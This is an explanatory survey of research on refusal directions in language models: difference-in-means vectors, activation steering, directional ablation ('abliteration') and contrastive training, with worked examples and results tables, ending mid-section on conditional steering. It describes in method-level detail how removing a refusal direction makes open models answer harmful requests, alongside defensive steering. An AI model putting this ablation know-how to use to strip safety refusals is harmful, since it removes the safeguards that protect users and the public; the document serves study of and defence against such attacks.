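# Refusal directions, activation steering and contrastive training on the hidden activations of language models

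## Activations, directions and contrast pairs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It computes this prediction in stages, and the long list of numbers it holds for one piece of text at one stage is an activation, also called a "hidden state" or "representation". Developers mostly make models safer from the outside, by writing instructions, filtering answers or training on examples of good answers. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have worked on the activations instead. They look for the direction among activations that is associated with refusing a harmful request, add or remove such directions while the model runs (activation steering), and train models to separate the activations of harmful and harmless text. These methods all depend on a link between where activations lie and what the model then writes, and researchers still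 disagree about how close that link is.

### From text to activations

Almost every large language model is a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard design. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which might become token number 1777, with a vector that starts with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, such as "sleeps", and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

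Each layer has two components that act on the vector. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin use a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector for "it" takes up information from "chicken" and "road", the two things the word could refer to. A small feedforward network then works on each token's vector separately. By the last token of a prompt, the vector can carry information about the entire request, so researchers usually measure there to predict how a model will respond.

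Each of the two components computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a picture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in some of the early steering work, the stream is 1,600 numbers wide for every token. The additive design also makes steering easy to try, because a vector that a researcher adds enters the stream in the same way as a layer's own contribution, and every later layer computes from the sum.

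### How chat models come to refuse

A base model, which has been trained only on raw text, does not refuse requests, and often it does not answer them either. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with a similar request. Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate good responses to many instructions. In preference alignment, it learns to favour the answer that a human or machine judge rated best out of two or more.

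Models learn to refuse from the same data. In one study that the textbook describes, researchers collected harmful questions (such as how to embezzle money), had a language model paraphrase them and write safe refusals, checked the answers by hand, and mixed the results into a large instruction dataset. Five hundred such examples were enough to reduce the model's harmfulness substantially. This kind of training acts on the words of the answer and does not specify how the model should represent a harmful request internally. A "refusal direction", if one exists, is therefore a by-product of training that researchers have to look for.

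A jailbreak is an input or a modification that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are just prompts, while others require access to the model's weights, the numbers learned during training, and so work only on models that an attacker can download or otherwise alter. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer. The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests.

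*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores. One checks whether the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the other comes from a separate model that classifies the content as safe or unsafe. Checking only for stock phrases would count gibberish from a broken-down model as not refusing, but would miss that the gibberish doesn't help anyone do harm.

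### Directions, contrasts and probes

Geometrically a vector is a point in space, or the arrow from the origin to that point. To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and sum the products; the result is their dot product. Long vectors give large dot products whatever way they point, so researchers usually divide by both lengths. That gives the cosine similarity, which Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, writes as

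cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A direction is a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. Much of the field assumes that models represent concepts as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis.

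To find a direction for some behaviour, researchers start from a contrast pair: two inputs, or two sets of inputs, that differ in that behaviour and as little else as possible. They record the activations on both sides, average each side and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference-in-means vector,

r = (mean activation on side A) − (mean activation on side B)

Teams build the contrast in different ways. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions with the answer letter already filled in. The two versions of a question differ only in the final "A" or "B", one of which stands for the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues average the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, without matching the prompts one to one. They do this at every layer and at each of the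 formatting tokens that follow the user's request, which gives them many candidate vectors to choose from.

Subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sides, including unwanted ones. Harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, for example, will tend to differ in topic and phrasing too. Panickssery and colleagues found that even with tightly matched multiple-choice pairs, activations always separate by letter, "A" from "B", whatever the letter stands for. That difference cancels only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, saw diminishing returns from more data at around 80 samples, and their vectors worked reliably only on inputs like those they came from.

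A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. The difference-in-means vector can serve as a crude probe that labels an activation "harmful" when its dot product with the vector is large.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two harmful prompts score 4 and 2, and two harmless prompts score 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is one measure of separability, which is how well the two classes of activations can be told apart. Because it depends only on the ranking, a high AUROC doesn't determine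 where to put the threshold. It also doesn't show what the model does with the property.

### Adding, removing and training

The simplest way to use r is to add it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + r

often with a multiplier in front of r to set the strength. Arditi and colleagues do this at a single layer, for all tokens. Strength has a cost: Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, and they limited the range for that reason.

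Removing a direction takes a different formula. Write r̂ for the unit vector along r. Directional ablation subtracts from x its projection on r̂, the part of x that lies along that direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, because a component that one layer removes, a later one could write back.

A two-dimensional example shows how adding a direction differs from ablating it. If harmful prompts have the mean activation (4, 1) and harmless prompts have the mean (1, 1), then r = (3, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0), so the first coordinate is the refusal axis and the second carries everything else. Adding r to a harmless prompt's activation at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 2), level with the harmful mean on the refusal axis. Ablating the direction then gives (0, 2) rather than the original (1, 2), because ablation sets the first coordinate to 0, while the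 harmless mean on that axis is 1. Subtracting r would undo the addition. Ablation has no inverse, since (4, 2), (1, 2) and (−3, 2) all become (0, 2). Addition shifts every activation by 3 along the refusal axis regardless of where it starts, so a harmful prompt already at (4, 2) moves to (7, 2), well past the harmful mean.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) address the gap between 0 and 1 in this example in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They object that ablation treats the origin as the point of "no refusal", although typical activations often lie far from it. They instead remove the component along r, add back the harmless mean's component, and then add r times a chosen number α. In the example, this moves any prompt to 1 on the refusal axis when α = 0 and to 4 when α = 1.

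They tried this on ten models. In RWKV v5, a recurrent network, plain ablation reduced the output to stray characters, while the corrected version produced fluent text. In Llama 3 8B, a transformer, the correction made refusal depend much more on α and much less on the prompt. However, control was closest to complete when α was −0.5 and 1.5, not 0 and 1 as the derivation predicts. The choice of zero point can therefore matter a great deal in some models, but even with a better one, a straight-line model of refusal fits imperfectly.

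Steering leaves the weights alone. The remaining option is to change them, with a training loss on the activations (a loss is the quantity that training makes small). An early version is the low-rank representation adaptation of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They keep a frozen copy of the model and run the same text through it under two contrasting prompts, which gives a difference vector v. The target for each activation is its original value plus a multiple of v. They then train small add-on matrices until the altered model's activations come close to the target:

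loss = | x_new − (x_old + αv) |

Afterwards the add-ons merge into the weights, and the model runs without extra computation. Contrastive activation objectives, which pull some activations together and push others apart, belong to the same family of methods.

### A short history

In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen". By 2022, researchers were using optimisation to search for vectors that would make a frozen language model produce a given sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (August 2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed a vector without optimisation, by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added it to the residual stream, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In October, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation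 engineering and divided it into reading representations and controlling them. Contrastive activation addition followed in December, using an average over hundreds of pairs instead of a single pair. The paper is cited under either Rimsky or Panickssery because its first author has published under both names. Arditi and colleagues applied the method to refusal in 2024. *REVEAL* (2026) still divides the field into reading and control. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), another recent summary, adds that a steering vector's effect varies with the layer, token position, strength and context, and that many researchers now learn their interventions by training instead of taking a plain difference.

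### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Refusal is a direction in activation space" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a model has a direction for refusal or harmfulness can mean that a probe can read that property from the activations. High accuracy on fresh data supports this claim, but the claim is about correlation and leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Zou and colleagues found that the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model contained information that the model's own choices did not follow. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model gave the highest probability to the right answer only 29.9% of the time, while a direction read from its activations picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time.

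It can also mean that changing the activations changes the behaviour. Only an intervention can show this, and Zou and colleagues distinguish several. Stimulating or suppressing a direction tests whether it has an effect. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Removing the concept completely and then restoring only that direction tests whether it is enough on its own. Zou and colleagues also warn that a direction that is good for reading may be poor for control. A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a change in behaviour does not by itself prove that the model normally relies on that direction. In Panickssery and colleagues' work on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the evidence from reading and from steering roughly agrees. Activations on the refusal questions separate visibly from layer 10 on, and steering has its largest effect around layer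 13.

It can also mean that training a model to have a certain geometry gives it a certain behaviour. Successful steering makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because a steering vector makes one known change to a fixed network, whereas training may alter the weights in any way that lowers the loss. The activations might move as intended at the layers and on the texts that the loss covers, but later layers might compensate for the change, or an unfamiliar phrasing of the same harmful request might still produce the old behaviour. A falling loss shows that the geometry has changed, but finding out whether the model now refuses what it should requires testing its answers, including its answers to prompts written to break it.

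## Theory: when a direction should control behaviour

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are directions that add and scale. If it is right, steering should work, but a particular vector will control a behaviour only if the contrast used to derive it isolated the right direction and later layers respond stably to that direction. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

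### The hypothesis and its two tenets

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised the hypothesis by describing features as directions in activation space. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) conceded that this wording had mixed up two claims. The first is that each feature takes up a single dimension, and the second, which Anthropic considers the one that matters, is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that they add and scale. Most research on model internals could adapt if some features needed more than one dimension, as the days of the week would if a model arranged them in a circle, but researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features were not linear.

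*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes Anthropic's two tenets and then argues against them. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several features at once by adding their vectors, so the activation for informal feedback would be a feedback vector plus an informality vector. "Intensity as scaling" means that a vector's length represents the strength of the feature, or the model's confidence in it. For example, a text that is probably about Monday would get a shorter Monday vector than a text that is certainly about Monday.

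Together the tenets let us write any activation as a weighted sum,

x = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + β₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of a feature and each β is how strongly that feature is present. Now suppose a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of x with some vector w. Adding c·v₁ to x changes that reading by c(w · v₁), whatever x was to begin with. This is why a vector computed from a few hundred prompts might work on all the others.

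The same picture predicts how behaviour should change with steering strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models each unit of steering as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour, which gives an S-shaped curve in probability. If that amount is 1, a behaviour that starts at 50% rises to 73% after one unit, 88% after two and 95% after three. The measured effects were roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that.

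Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. If we space their directions 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5, so adding one unit of the first concept lowers the reading of each of the others by half a unit. Spaces with thousands of dimensions allow much smaller overlaps, but some side effects remain even when the hypothesis is exactly true.

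Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, think that whether the hypothesis is true is a badly posed question. The strong version, that all features are linear, already has counterexamples, such as small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version, that some features are linear, can't be refuted, because its defenders can always reply that a feature that failed the test wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would rather test one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset, and separate whether a linear probe can read the feature from whether the model uses it. The result can depend on which feature is chosen. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

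The proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the model picks a token. But experiments find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers. One study of six behaviours, including refusal, found the best results at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has derived from first principles that refusal should have a direction in these middle layers.

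### What a mean difference recovers

Suppose the hypothesis holds anyway. Write v₀ for the direction we want, α for its strength, and lump everything else into the remaining terms:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

Because averaging is linear, the difference-in-means vector for a contrast between sides A and B is

r = Δα · v₀ + Σ Δβᵢ · vᵢ

where Δ stands for the mean on side A minus the mean on side B. Any constant offset that all activations share cancels. So does every feature with the same mean on both sides, however much it varies from prompt to prompt, which is why the prompts don't need to come in matched pairs. A feature whose mean differs stays in r, in proportion to the difference.

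Suppose the harmful prompts are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking. Refusal averages 1 on the harmful prompts and 0 on the harmless ones, and a "chemistry" feature, at right angles to refusal, averages 4 and 0 on the same two groups. The difference in means is then r = (1, 4), whose cosine similarity with the true refusal direction (1, 0) is only 0.24. Adding r to the activations for a cooking question adds one unit of refusal and four units of chemistry.

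Ablation results are more misleading. Ablating r from a typical harmful chemistry prompt at (1, 4) leaves (0, 0), so the refusal disappears and the direction appears to work. Ablating r from a harmful prompt on another subject, at (1, 0), leaves (0.94, −0.24), so nearly all the refusal remains. A contaminated direction can therefore pass a test on new prompts from the same collection but fail on others.

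More data won't fix this. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if the concept examples stay fixed, the total variance of the mean difference falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples. Doubling N halves this variance but doesn't change the 4 in the example.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) contrasts items that models got right with items they got wrong, on a task of judging whether one statement entails or contradicts another. On contradiction items, being right nearly always meant outputting "contradiction" and being wrong meant outputting "entailment". A vector meant to capture good reasoning would therefore mostly capture a preference for one label. Using the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) instead of the mean difference didn't help,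 and steering with it lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%. The suggested remedies include balancing the right and wrong answers by label and removing the part of the vector that points towards the label words.

Balancing works only for confounds that someone has identified. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as likely confounds and warns that hidden imbalances can remain after explicit balancing. Its method compares the target class with the average of many classes, then suppresses the variation that the target shares with them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about contamination from finite data and adds a synthetic test in which the features are known in advance.

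### A cleaner contrast that failed

The algebra implies that, for refusal, the harmful and harmless prompts should cover the same topics, so that the topic terms cancel. Petrov (2026) tried this in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* and got the opposite of the expected result. ("Abliteration" means removing refusal directions from a model's weights.) Petrov used Qwen 3.5 2B and 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. He compared these prompts either with 400 general harmless prompts or with harmless prompts written for each category, such as questions about defensive cybersecurity to match the hacking requests. He then used a clustering method to extract several directions per layer, and removed them from one layer at a time.

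The original model refused all ten test prompts. Refusals fell to zero at six layers with the unmatched contrast, but stayed at nine or ten at every layer and strength with the matched contrast. The matched differences were also about a tenth as long as the unmatched ones.

Petrov attributes the failure to that shortness, arguing that the topic component, though irrelevant to refusal, makes the vector long enough to have an effect. This can't be right for standard ablation, which uses the unit vector r̂. Since r and r/10 have the same r̂, they produce exactly the same edit. *Selective Steering* (2026), for instance, divides the mean difference by its length when extracting the direction. Length would matter if the code skipped that step, because the subtracted term (r · x) r is proportional to the square of r's length, so a vector ten times shorter would have a hundredth of the effect. But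 rescaling the vector would then fix the problem, and the topic matching would not be to blame.

A vector's length could matter indirectly. The matched prompts may activate refusal a little (a question about penetration testing sits close to hacking), which shrinks Δα, while sampling noise and leftover imbalances need not shrink with it. Normalising then magnifies the noise as well as the signal. Yet the measured directions don't look that noisy. Petrov compared them with the activation differences between 18 pairs of refused and answered prompts on the same topic. The average cosine was 68.9% for the unmatched directions, which worked, and 60.2% for an orthogonalised version of the matched ones, which failed as completely as the originals. That gap seems too small to explain such different outcomes. The result is a reason not to assume that a cleaner contrast gives a working direction, but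 it comes from one small model with an unusual architecture, and its cause is unknown. Repeating the comparison with both sets of vectors normalised would be an easy way to find out more.

### Whether the direction is unique

A vector that steers well is easy to mistake for *the* direction that the model uses. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations could single it out, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not. For a small steering strength c, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

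change in output ≈ c · Jv

where the matrix J records how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If some vector n has Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect, as do v + 2n, v + 3n and so on. Infinitely many vectors steer identically, and behaviour alone can't show which one the model "really" uses.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that such an n exists. J has about 50,000 rows, one for each vocabulary token, and only a few thousand columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee one. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and Jn would have to be zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by counting the dimensions in which activations vary across 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 139, depending on the model and layer. But if each prompt supplied one activation, the count could never have exceeded 200. They acknowledge that they have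 not shown that the directions in which activations barely vary are the ones that don't affect outputs.

The experiments tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random unit vector at right angles to v shifted classifiers' scores of the text by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But adding one as long as v moved the models' own output scores 85–105% as far as steering with v had in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. So the outputs differed, even if the classifiers rated them about equally formal or polite. In another test, two extraction methods gave sentiment vectors for Llama that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but had similar effects. Very different vectors may steer alike, or neither vector may have done much to sentiment.

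It seems safer to make the weaker claim that several quite different vectors can produce about the same behaviour. In 2024 jacob g w, working in the MATS research training programme, found sets of mutually orthogonal steering vectors in a language model that activated very similar behaviours. Recovery can work better with extra assumptions about structure. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) tested concepts much simpler than refusal, using pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as gender, tense or negation. The recovered differences within each category had an average correlation above 0.86.

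The fact that many vectors can produce the same steering effect hardly matters if the aim is only to steer, but it becomes a problem when a vector is used to read activations. Even if v and v + n steer identically, probes along them give different scores whenever an activation has a component along n. Success at steering therefore doesn't validate a vector as a detector.

### One vector, four tasks

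All of this assumes the two tenets. Hewitt tested them directly in November 2026, using vectors learned by gradient descent rather than averaged from examples. The training raised the probability of the desired responses and penalised drift from the original model's output. One of the four tasks was to produce negative sentiment, such as a gloomy response to a request for a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop.

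In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single vector together with four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model for only one of the four tasks. Lengthening the vector therefore produced a different behaviour, whereas it would have produced more of the same behaviour if scaling the vector controlled intensity.

In the second, Hewitt learned two vectors, each of which steered the model towards its own task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the sum should have steered it towards both original tasks.

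An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. An optimiser could search thousands of dimensions for a vector with strange properties, while the hypothesis covers only the features a model has learned. Hewitt sees no reason to consider averaged vectors more natural, since means of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and learned vectors steer better while damaging the text less. A 2026 post by Africa, *Some intuitions on steering vectors*, defends difference-in-means vectors partly on grounds of naturalness. Hewitt grants that this intuition has some merit, but thinks anyone who relies on it should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, which may well be possible.

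The experiments refute the common inference that if adding a vector produces behaviour X, its direction means X. They don't measure how often an ordinary refusal vector changes its meaning with strength, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The S-shaped curves in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* are compatible with both results, since a network can respond almost linearly to small pushes along a direction and very differently to larger ones. A developer who has tested a vector at one strength knows little about how it will act at three times that strength, or alongside a second vector.

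### What a contrastive loss guarantees

Contrastive training approaches geometry from the other side. Instead of looking for a direction that already exists, it forces the activations into a chosen arrangement. A common form is the InfoNCE loss, which Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, use to isolate facts that a model should forget. For one example, the loss is

loss = −log( P / (P + N) )

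P is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the other examples of the same class, and N is the same sum over examples of different classes. Similarity is measured by the cosine, and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

The loss falls when P grows or N shrinks. P is largest when all examples of a class point the same way, with cosine 1. The smallest possible N depends on whether the activations can have negative entries. Zehavi and colleagues apply the loss to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Two such lists can't have a negative cosine, so the loss can at best push different classes to a cosine of 0, which is a right angle. Ordinary activations can have negative entries, so the loss would push two classes to point in opposite directions unless it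 stops decreasing once they are at right angles. Cosine doesn't depend on length, so activations of the same class coincide exactly only if the loss uses distances or the activations are first scaled to a common length.

With one example on each side and τ = 1, the loss at right angles is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. At τ = 0.1 it is below 0.0001. A loss that close to zero indicates complete success only for the geometry of the training examples.

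Separating harmful from benign text in the activations implies nothing about a model's outputs, because the outputs depend on how later layers use the activations. Suppose two models both place benign text at (1, 0) and harmful text at (0, 1), so they separate the texts perfectly and have the same contrastive loss. In the first model, a later layer determines refusal by adding the two coordinates. It gets 1 for both texts, so the model treats them alike. In the second model, that layer subtracts the first coordinate from the second. It gets −1 for the benign text and 1 for the harmful text, so the model can refuse only the harmful one.

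The converse holds as well: geometry can change completely while behaviour stays fixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath include a short proof. Multiply every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix A, and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of A. The two changes cancel, and every output is exactly as before. Suppose that harmful and benign activations start out almost parallel, at (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.995. Some A moves them to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Training could find this solution, reach the optimum of the loss, and leave the model just as willing to help with harmful requests. (Real transformers have features that restrict such exact swaps, but a network doesn't need an exact one to compensate.)

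Rotations preserve the cosine between two directions, but most other invertible matrices change it, so whether two classes are orthogonal depends partly on the coordinates a network happens to use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point by describing the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

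Freezing the later layers rules out this kind of compensation, but it also means that those layers receive harmful text in a form that never occurred in their training. If the loss keeps benign activations unchanged, behaviour on benign text should stay the same. However, the loss doesn't determine what the frozen layers will output from the displaced activations, which might be a refusal, gibberish or a harmful answer. To get a refusal in particular, the training has to either include a term for the output or move the activations to a region where the later layers are already known to produce refusals.

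## Intervention experiments: adding and removing a refusal direction

To find out whether a real model has a direction that controls refusal, researchers have to change its activations and read its answers. Arditi and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2024, on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, they found a direction that largely stopped the model from refusing when they removed it and made it refuse almost anything when they added it. Later teams have tried adding a refusal direction to defend against jailbreaks. Their main difficulty is getting a model to refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones.

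### Finding the direction and removing it

Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate vector per layer and formatting token from their 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, which gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They tested each candidate on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusals of the harmful prompts. The chosen vector also had to make the model refuse harmless prompts when added, and barely change the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts when removed. At this stage they estimated refusal from the probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

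They then tested the selected directions on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered both the stock-phrase score and the classifier's safety score, so the models were giving harmful answers, not gibberish. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests as well.

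### How far "necessary and sufficient" goes

Researchers often summarise these results by calling the direction necessary for refusal, meaning that the model doesn't refuse without it, and sufficient, meaning that adding it produces a refusal whatever the prompt. The forum post that previewed the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), hypothesises that the direction is a bottleneck, and that many kinds of harmful request all lead to refusal by activating this single feature. This would explain both properties.

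Whether the direction is necessary for refusal depends on the prompt. On another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt (the text a developer places before the conversation), but only 22.6% of the time with its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time with it and 74.8% without it. The models probably differ because Llama 2's default prompt contains long safety instructions, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. So an explicit instruction can still prevent harmful answers from Llama 2, through some mechanism that remains after the direction is removed.

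The evidence for sufficiency is also weaker than the word suggests. In the strict test described by Zou and colleagues, researchers would remove the whole concept and then restore only this direction. Arditi and colleagues instead added the vector to an intact model, so its effect may have depended on other representations in the model. They had also picked the vector partly because it induced refusal. It worked on new test prompts too, so the result wasn't a fluke of the validation prompts, but the model could still have other such directions, and later experiments have found several.

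### Choosing a direction without refusal phrases

Researchers who select a vector by its effect on opening tokens assume they know how the model words a refusal. Such a test would count an answer that starts "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss a refusal that starts "Here's why I cannot help". In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead choose among the same kind of candidate vectors by comparing activations.

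They first find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations. For each candidate vector, they run harmless prompts with the vector added and harmful prompts with it removed, average the activations at those layers, and compute

score = cos(harmless + r, harmful) + cos(harmful with r removed, harmless)

The highest-scoring candidate is the one that best makes the model's activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and vice versa. For every candidate r, adding r to the average harmless activation gives exactly the average harmful activation at the layer and token where r was measured, so the candidates differ in how well the change carries through to other positions and later layers. The method doesn't depend on how refusals are worded, but it does use the model's outputs, because Siu and colleagues discard candidates that change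 the output probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Their description of it as entirely independent of the outputs is therefore slightly too strong.

They tested the chosen directions on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts. They used plain ablation and addition, as well as the corrected version by Marshall and colleagues, which restores the average for harmless prompts after removing the direction. The table shows the results for six models.

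| Model | Harmful answers after removal, plain | Harmful answers after removal, corrected | Harmless requests refused after addition, plain | Harmless requests refused after addition, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 78% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 81% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% | 57% | 69% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
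| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% | 2% | 76% |

Plain ablation of the direction produced no harmful answers in Gemma 2 27B, which on its own would make the model a counterexample to the single-direction claim. The phrase-based method failed to converge on this model. With the corrected formula, the direction works moderately well. The better zero point may explain the improvement, but so may the number of layers changed, since plain ablation changes every layer and the corrected version changes only one. In the two largest models, removing the direction works well but adding it often fails to produce a refusal, so the evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is weaker for them than for the 8B and 9B models.

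Siu and colleagues also tried a case in which phrase matching is useless. They used a system prompt to make the models refuse every request, harmful or not, and later tested the resulting directions without it. Removal worked about as well as before when the system prompt affected only the prompts used to choose a direction, but results varied widely between models when it also affected the prompts used to compute the vectors. After plain ablation, the share of harmful answers fell to 17% in Qwen2.5 72B but rose to 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

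They take this as a sign that refusal stays linearly separable even when the outputs show no contrast. But if the model refuses everything, refusal is present on both sides of the contrast and should largely cancel in the difference in means. That would leave whatever else separates the prompts, most obviously a difference in how the model represents harmful and harmless ones. A vector of this kind still removed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the "refusal direction" there may be partly a harmfulness direction, with refusal following from it. Siu and colleagues also propose the method for auditing models that misrepresent themselves in tests, though a model that follows an instruction to refuse is a fairly easy substitute for one that is concealing something.

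### Adding the direction as a defence

The simplest defence is to add a refusal vector to every prompt at low strength. Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) call this Refusal Activation Steering in *Always Refuse*, a short AAAI paper. They averaged activations for about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, chose layer 20 because it separated the two groups best, and added the vector while the model generated the first few tokens of its answer.

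The paper's headline figures, a 52% higher refusal rate and a 40% lower attack success rate, are relative changes. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones that resemble them, steering raised refusals from 41.3% to 62.8% of all prompts and reduced harmful answers from 51.9% to 31.3%. A system prompt telling the model to act responsibly reduced harmful answers only to 47.3%.

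Over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 7.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6.7% under the system prompt. That is an increase from 11 refusals to 15 on 210 prompts, so the true increase could easily be zero or several times larger. It makes sense that mild steering would be somewhat selective, because the model would still answer most requests it was almost certain to answer before. Steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.1% to 68.6%. If it did this by adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of refusing, the same amount would raise a 5.2% refusal rate only to about 13%.

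The published formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, the reverse of the order Arditi and colleagues use. Adding that vector should shift activations toward the safe average and so reduce refusals. A negative steering strength or a misprint would explain why the results differ, but the paper doesn't give the strength.

Steering worked well when the harmful intent was explicit, as in defamatory fiction, but tended to fail on technical requests such as chemical mixtures and hypothetical software exploits. Borah and colleagues speculate that the refusal direction is too entangled with factual knowledge in these cases. These failures are more worrying than the average result because they occur on requests where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

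### Steering only when a condition is met

A stronger push needs a way to leave harmless prompts alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, add a switch. Their method, CAST, uses one vector v to produce refusals and a second vector c to detect the prompts that should get them:

x′ = x + f · αv

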